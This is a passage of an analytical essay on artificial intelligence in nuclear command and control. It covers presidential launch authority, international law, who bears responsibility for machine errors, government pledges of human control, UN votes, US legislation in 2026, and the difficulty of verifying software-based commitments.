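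That objection applies to only part of the president's power. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, points out that only retaliation can be so urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Even retaliation can wait when submarines are sure to survive. A lack of time therefore justifies much less one-person authority than American presidents have.

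Deterrence is a better argument for letting the president launch without Congress. The United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first if necessary to protect its allies. An enemy might doubt that threat if Congress had to vote on it, and a public debate would give the enemy time to hide its forces or strike first. Scarry's supporters could answer that the country should not make a threat that its legislature would refuse to carry out. Evidence about warning times cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much say a democracy may give up for safety. In 2017 a congressional committee considered limits on the president's launch power for the first time in over forty years, but reached no agreement, according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*.

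Van Buuren thinks reform could make nuclear policy considerably more democratic, but never democratic enough. Voters can normally remove a leader and reverse a bad policy, but they could not reverse a launch. People in targeted and neutral states also have no say in a decision that could kill or starve them, and a vote in Congress would not give them one. Scarry cites research on nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) that estimates 2 billion deaths from a small nuclear war and 5 billion from a large one. More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons. Many other national decisions, including those on ordinary wars and carbon emissions, also affect people abroad who have no say in them, but few could do so much harm so fast.

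### The 1996 opinion and human judgement

States without nuclear weapons have a voice in the United Nations General Assembly, which in 1994 asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the court held unanimously that any use must comply with the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The law protecting neutral states also applies, which matters because fallout crosses borders.

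The judges then split seven to seven, and the casting vote of the court's president decided the result. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival.

The opinion does not discuss machines, but a leader who relied on that possible exception would have to judge whether an attack was happening, whether it threatened the state's survival, and whether a strike would do more harm to civilians than its military value could justify. Software can help determine whether an attack is happening and can estimate how many people a strike would kill. It cannot measure military advantage and civilian lives on a common scale, because the law does not provide one, so a person has to decide how much harm is too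 much.

The exception would have no factual basis after a false alarm, because nobody had attacked and the state would not actually be defending itself, whatever its leader believed. Lawyers who review strike options in peacetime cannot prevent this, because they have to assume the circumstances in which each option would be used. A strike that would be a proportionate response to a real attack could be a massacre if the alarm was false.

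None of this proves that the law requires a human to make the decision. Someone could argue that a machine would comply better if it distinguished targets more accurately. But the law places its duties on people. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not joined that protocol, and Britain and France say that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. Even so, the wording shows that responsibility can begin with the planners, long before a leader gives an order.

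### Who answers for a machine's error

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons three years later. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict everything it will do. The machine cannot usefully be blamed, since punishing it would achieve nothing. So when it makes a serious mistake, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

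The opposing view is that a person is already responsible under existing law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A leader who orders a strike is more directly responsible. On this view, a warning program is equipment, like a radar. Russia told the UN in 2024 that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force, and China wrote in 2025 that humans must take "ultimate responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association.

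Naming the person who made the decision does not establish guilt, however. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. He was wrong, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was real. A president who launched on a false warning could offer the same defence. The better the machine's record, the more reasonable it would have been to trust it, and the harder it could be to blame anyone who did so when it was wrong.

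The people who approved the program would have a weaker excuse. In the earlier example, improved satellites gave about one false alarm every 19 years. Over 40 years of service, the chance of at least one is about 88% (1 − e^(−40/19)). Anyone who approved that system and a plan to act on its alarms within minutes could foresee that a false alarm would probably come. People can be responsible for accepting a known risk, even though the gap argument is right that no one can foresee each particular error.

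That responsibility is often divided among many people. Several people could have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, including the superiors who refused NORAD a separate test computer. None of them caused the alarms alone, and each could blame someone else. International law partly avoids the problem by holding a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is to blame.

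People may face little accountability even for a decision that was clearly theirs. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's computer had been right, so the crew could not blame a machine error. The US Navy still punished no one, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

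Command responsibility is therefore the better way to decide who should answer for a launch, but governments may not enforce it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have not joined the International Criminal Court. Britain and France have, but France declared on joining that the court's rules on war crimes do not cover nuclear weapons. After a nuclear war there might be no working court. Responsibility would do more good if governments assigned it beforehand, for example by requiring a named official to sign for a warning program's expected false-alarm rate. That official would have a personal reason to question the figure while there was still time to change the system.

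## Promises, laws and ways to check human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised or endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collected the wording in July 2026, lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea. The promises sound alike but cover different steps in the process from sensor to weapon. A government could keep several of them even if software gave its leader false information about an attack.

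### What the pledges cover

In 2021 a US national commission on artificial intelligence recommended a pledge that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That wording covers the warning and intelligence that inform a leader's decision, as well as the order and the crews who carry it out.

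That October the Biden administration's review of nuclear policy used similar wording, but referred to a human "in the loop" instead of human "control and involvement". The American version also covers decisions to end nuclear use, so it seems to rule out software that calls off a strike by itself. A document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated the joint paper's language, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it.

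In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower pledge. They affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but didn't mention what informs that decision or how it is carried out. It is the only one of these pledges that two rivals made together.

In its own white paper a year later, China called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in order "to prevent unauthorized actions". Britain had promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged every nuclear-weapon state to do the same.

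Russia told the UN in 2024 that "meaningful human control" has no clear definition in international law and should stay out of international agreements, as should "explainability" and several similar terms. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, under the strict oversight of its top political and military leaders (both texts are in unofficial translation). Perimeter is hard to reconcile with that description because the Soviet Union built it to work after those leaders were dead, although one of them would have had to switch it on first.

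In its May 2026 report to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". This wording drops the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", which required a person at every critical step. The newer wording might require only one person somewhere in the process, though "in all cases" suggests that the drafters did not intend to weaken the promise.

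In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle applies only after the President has decided. The section uses the word "should" and is a statement of policy rather than a ban.

### Testing the pledges on a false warning

Suppose a machine-learning program combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports, with high confidence, that an attack is under way. The officer on duty sees only the combined assessment, finds nothing to contradict it and passes it on. The leader hears a one-minute briefing and orders a launch. Officers authenticate the order, and crews turn their keys. People act at every stage after the first, but the false warning still leads to nuclear war.

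| Text | Does it cover the faulty warning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Yes | A warning informs the decision |
| Military AI summit, 2024 | Yes | Same wording |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Probably | It covers "informing", perhaps less strictly |
| Pakistan's statement | Arguably | A leader with a false picture may lack "meaningful" control |
| Russia's report, 2026 | Unclear | The "decisive role" could be the leader's alone |
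| China's white paper, 2025 | Probably not | It concerns weapons and unauthorized acts, and this launch was authorized |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | No | Political control of the weapons was intact |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | A human made the decision |
| India's statement, 2026 | No | It covers decisions only |
| Section 1638, on human action | No | It covers carrying out the decision |

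Even the texts that cover the warning might not have prevented the launch. A critic could argue that an officer who cannot detect an error has no real control over the warning. The government could reply that the officer was free to withhold the report, and that this satisfies "control and involvement". The wording doesn't settle the argument, because none of the pledges requires that the person have time, independent information, or permission to say no.

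The narrow pledges also cover what governments already have the most reason to do. Leaders seldom want to give away the power to decide, and the Soviet Union rejected full automation though no treaty required it to. The pressure to save minutes and handle more data is greatest in warning, intelligence and planning, which only the wider wording covers. Biden and Xi therefore ruled out something that neither government is known to want. Their statement still gives later negotiators agreed wording to start from and would make a reversal embarrassing.

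### How the nuclear-armed states voted at the UN

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they apply them.

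The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined six nuclear-armed states in voting against. The reasons in the table come from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
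| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| Israel | Against | None in the RSIS account |
| North Korea | Against | None in the RSIS account |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states |
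| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside NC3, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None in the RSIS account |

France and Britain thus voted against a resolution whose preamble quotes their own 2022 pledge. This is not quite contradictory, because a state can more easily accept a promise it worded itself than a demand from others, and the resolution covers whole command systems, including parts that the pledge might not treat as critical. The stated complaint about benefits is partly fair, because the resolution mentions only AI's possible benefits for disarmament, such as help with verification, and omits possible improvements to warning. RSIS suspects that the nuclear-armed states mainly wanted to prevent new expectations about their behaviour.

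Russia's objection would be stronger if the nuclear-armed states were discussing the question among themselves, but the Arms Control Association finds no active talks between the major ones on how to put the principle into practice. Pakistan's objection is stronger because an intelligence agency's program outside NC3 could mislead a leader, and resolution 80/23 would not apply to it.

The resolution would cover the false warning described above, since warning computers are part of NC3. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and the resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

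The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. Its disarmament committee was voting on nuclear resolutions in late October and approved Japan's annual call to abolish nuclear weapons, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It is unclear whether the session has produced a successor to resolution 80/23. The NPT conference to which Washington and Moscow had sent their reports ended in May without consensus.

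States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*. Their declaration names "early warning systems", so it covers a false warning more clearly than any nuclear-armed state's pledge does. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into nuclear-test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Both concern tests carried out decades ago, and neither suggests that Britain or France will change how it runs its command system.

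### American rules in 2026

The United States had a stricter internal rule for about a year and a half. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that banned agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Agencies could not waive the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

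President Trump replaced the memorandum behind that framework on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it together with "associated guidance", which probably includes the framework and its nuclear ban. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The administration's May promise to other states still stands, but the rule that required American officials to follow such a promise has probably gone. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a replacement rule.

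Opinions of the memorandum differ. The privacy group EPIC titled its 2026 response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" and approved of the emphasis on testing and controllability. The memorandum does emphasize testing, since it orders standard test methods within 120 days. For nuclear decisions, however, the loss of a ban that nobody could waive would be a real change.

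The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would be enough. American targeting doctrine has also moved toward human monitoring. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, a revision approved in April describes current practice as a human initiating the action, and describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine concerns targeting in general, so it does not by itself break the nuclear pledge, but it shows how quickly the military's idea of sufficient human control can change in a related field.

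The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

Congress may go further than the President. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill's ban would be firmer than section 1638, which prohibits nothing, and would rule out the "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. But it is as narrow as the statement by Biden and Xi, so a president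 who ordered a launch because of a program's false warning would not have broken it.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out of its text. The text might therefore allow the future Vaddi described, in which a president approves a general option and software picks the individual strikes, because a human would still decide to launch.

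The ban has not become law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after a Senate motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and the size of the budget; the AI provisions were not the obstacle. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. The two chambers had apparently still not finished in early December.

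If they do not finish before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. They would be in a better position, though, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the committee's AI language largely follows, is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

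### Why software promises are hard to check

Arms inspectors can count missiles using satellite photographs of silos and the fixed number of launch tubes on a submarine, but they have almost nothing to count when checking a promise about software. The computer in a warning centre looks the same whether its program follows written rules or has learned from data, and whether or not it waits for an officer's approval.

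Programs are also easy to replace. If operators needed five minutes to restore the approved version and an inspector needed an hour to get from the gate to the console, no number of surprise visits would catch a violation.

Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to check that a state's approved program had not changed, without seeing the program. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. The state would give inspectors the hash of the approved program, and they would recalculate it later. But they would have to trust the computer that did the calculation, and a matching hash would not show what the program does. Even seeing the whole program would not fully solve that problem, because large models are hard to interpret.

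The human half of the promise is no easier to inspect. A visitor can confirm that an officer is sitting at the screen, but cannot easily tell whether the officer checks what it shows. Watching an exercise would help a little, though crews will probably be more careful than usual if they know they are being watched.

Secrecy limits how well outsiders can check human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS points out that governments design command and control systems to be isolated and opaque. An inspector who learned how a warning program separates missiles from background noise would also learn how to fool it. Physical measures, such as storing warheads apart from missiles, are easier to verify and reveal less.

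A government can at least check itself, but recent American evidence on that is not encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in the field. Four said their system's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

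Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance, so nobody is strictly obliged to follow them. Still, an official who does not know whether a system will have monitoring could hardly assure a foreign government that it will. The office that helps teach the principles had authority to hire 10 people and had filled 3 of those posts by February. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous weapons, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

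### Agreeing on words and limiting functions

States can hardly inspect each other's software, so the most useful proposals are those that would make a government safer even if no rival believed it had complied. Shared definitions do poorly by that standard, but they would help with other proposals. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that even "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon defines such weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of the technology inside. That approach could also work for nuclear command if the definition covered each step in the command chain separately.

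For early warning, "in the loop" might mean that an officer sees each sensor's own report and can withhold the combined assessment. The officer in the false-warning case would not have met that definition, so the government would have broken its promise before the alarm sounded, although under the present wording it could argue that it had kept the promise.

Governments may prefer the present wording for that reason. Russia cites missing definitions as grounds for refusing to commit itself, which could be an argument for writing some or a way of avoiding the subject. The United States has also never clearly defined the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its directive requires over the use of force. The Senate bill would add a requirement that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill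 still does not explain what the required judgement would look like.

Limits by function would set a different rule for each use instead of making one general promise. The Senate's launch ban is the simplest example, and states would give up little by accepting it, since no nuclear-armed state is known to want a machine that decides to launch on its own. Wider limits are harder to design. A ban on AI in nuclear targeting would have to specify which software counts, because computers have matched weapons to targets since the Cold War.

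The complaint about lost advantage applies most strongly to a ban on machine learning in early warning. Better software could make false alarms much rarer, and a state that refused it to demonstrate human control would give up that benefit. Requiring human approval at every step would also leave the President less time. If four programs stood between the satellite and the President, and a person had to spend 30 seconds approving each one's output, the President's seven minutes would shrink to five.

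The better rule for warning systems would therefore govern how officials use the software. A government could let machine learning filter and combine data, but require the display to also show the satellite and radar reports separately. Officers would keep most of the software's benefit and could still notice when two alarms had come from one fault. A rival could not verify that the rule was being followed, but both states would benefit because the one that adopted it would be less likely to launch by mistake.

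### Testing before use, and reviewing what goes wrong

A risk assessment before adoption would provide a written estimate of a program's risks before officers started to rely on it. For a warning program, it might list the expected false-alarm rate, the conditions under which the program had not been tested, and the other systems that shared its data. The Senate bill would require tests in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response. No assessment can measure how a program would handle a real nuclear attack because there is a lack of examples, but one that clearly stated this limit would at least show a commander how much of the confidence in the program was guesswork.

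The usual objection is delay. The June memorandum accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead. For a nuclear warning system, the harm from delay can be estimated using the invented figures from the earlier satellite example. A year of extra testing would keep the old software running and so lead to about half a false alarm more, on average, than switching at once. If the new program had a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cause five or more extra false alarms over its life, and testing was likely to find it, the year of testing would prevent roughly as many false alarms as it added. For a program that sorts maintenance records, a fault would do less harm, and the harm from delay could easily outweigh the benefit of testing. The length of testing should therefore depend on the program's function.

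Shanahan has proposed disclosing the use of AI in advice, which would cover assessments from outside NC3 that limits on NC3 cannot reach. But Pentagon staff now have AI tools on their desks, so a label saying "prepared with AI" will soon appear on nearly every document, and leaders will learn nothing from it. Disclosing which program and which data lay behind each judgement would be more useful than a general label. For example, a note that two reports shared a source would stop a president from counting one program's output twice.

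Secrecy is a weaker objection here, because the disclosure would stay inside the government. Agencies might still resist, since an analyst's judgement may carry less weight once readers know that a program drafted it. Sometimes it should, but people who distrust algorithms may also reject a sound assessment. A disclosure should therefore include any evidence of how well the program performs on that kind of question.

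Failure reviews have the best prospects in Congress. The Senate bill would create a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in the autonomous and AI systems it covers. The House bill would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon. Neither bill would necessarily cover the most secret nuclear systems.

A review that covers false alarms should record those that officers dismissed correctly as well as those they did not. The few famous cases cannot show how reliably officers catch false alarms, but a complete record of 300 independent false alarms, all caught, would make a failure rate above about 1% unlikely. A complete record would also show whether officers caught fewer false alarms after a new program was introduced, which would be especially important to know if trust in the program was growing faster than its accuracy.

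Reviewers have long tended to fix the immediate fault, as NORAD did after its false alarm of 1979, and a database cannot correct that tendency. They would learn more by asking which checks had failed to catch the fault, as Brown did in his memo to Carter.

### Talks between states

On the day it passed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also passed a resolution on military AI as a whole, by 167 votes to 5. The AI resolution provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare reports. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it.

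A meeting of nearly 200 states is a poor place to discuss warning systems. Russia has demanded that the nuclear-armed states talk first, which would be a more practical format if Russia means it. Without revealing any software, these states could explain what they count as AI, which steps always involve a person, and how they would tell a rival that a warning system had failed. They could also make sure that notices of missile and rocket launches reach radar crews. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crews.

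Officials who object to such exchanges reasonably fear that an enemy who knows officers wait for two kinds of sensor to agree will try to blind one of them, and that an enemy who knows the alarm threshold will try to stay under it. The threshold is the more sensitive fact because an attacker could use the number directly. The general rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, called dual phenomenology, has been public in the United States for years. Pakistan is right that states differ in how much they can safely disclose. A small force that relies on concealment has more to lose from openness than one with submarines at sea, so an exchange that required equal disclosure would probably exclude the states with the least time to assess a warning.

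Talks also depend on working relations, which may break down when states most need to talk. The United States and Russia have been unable to discuss even the locks on their weapons since 2014, although each would be safer if the other's locks worked. Biden and Xi reached their statement during a period of high tension, which shows that rivals can agree on something, but their governments have not publicly turned it into a procedure that officers on duty must follow.
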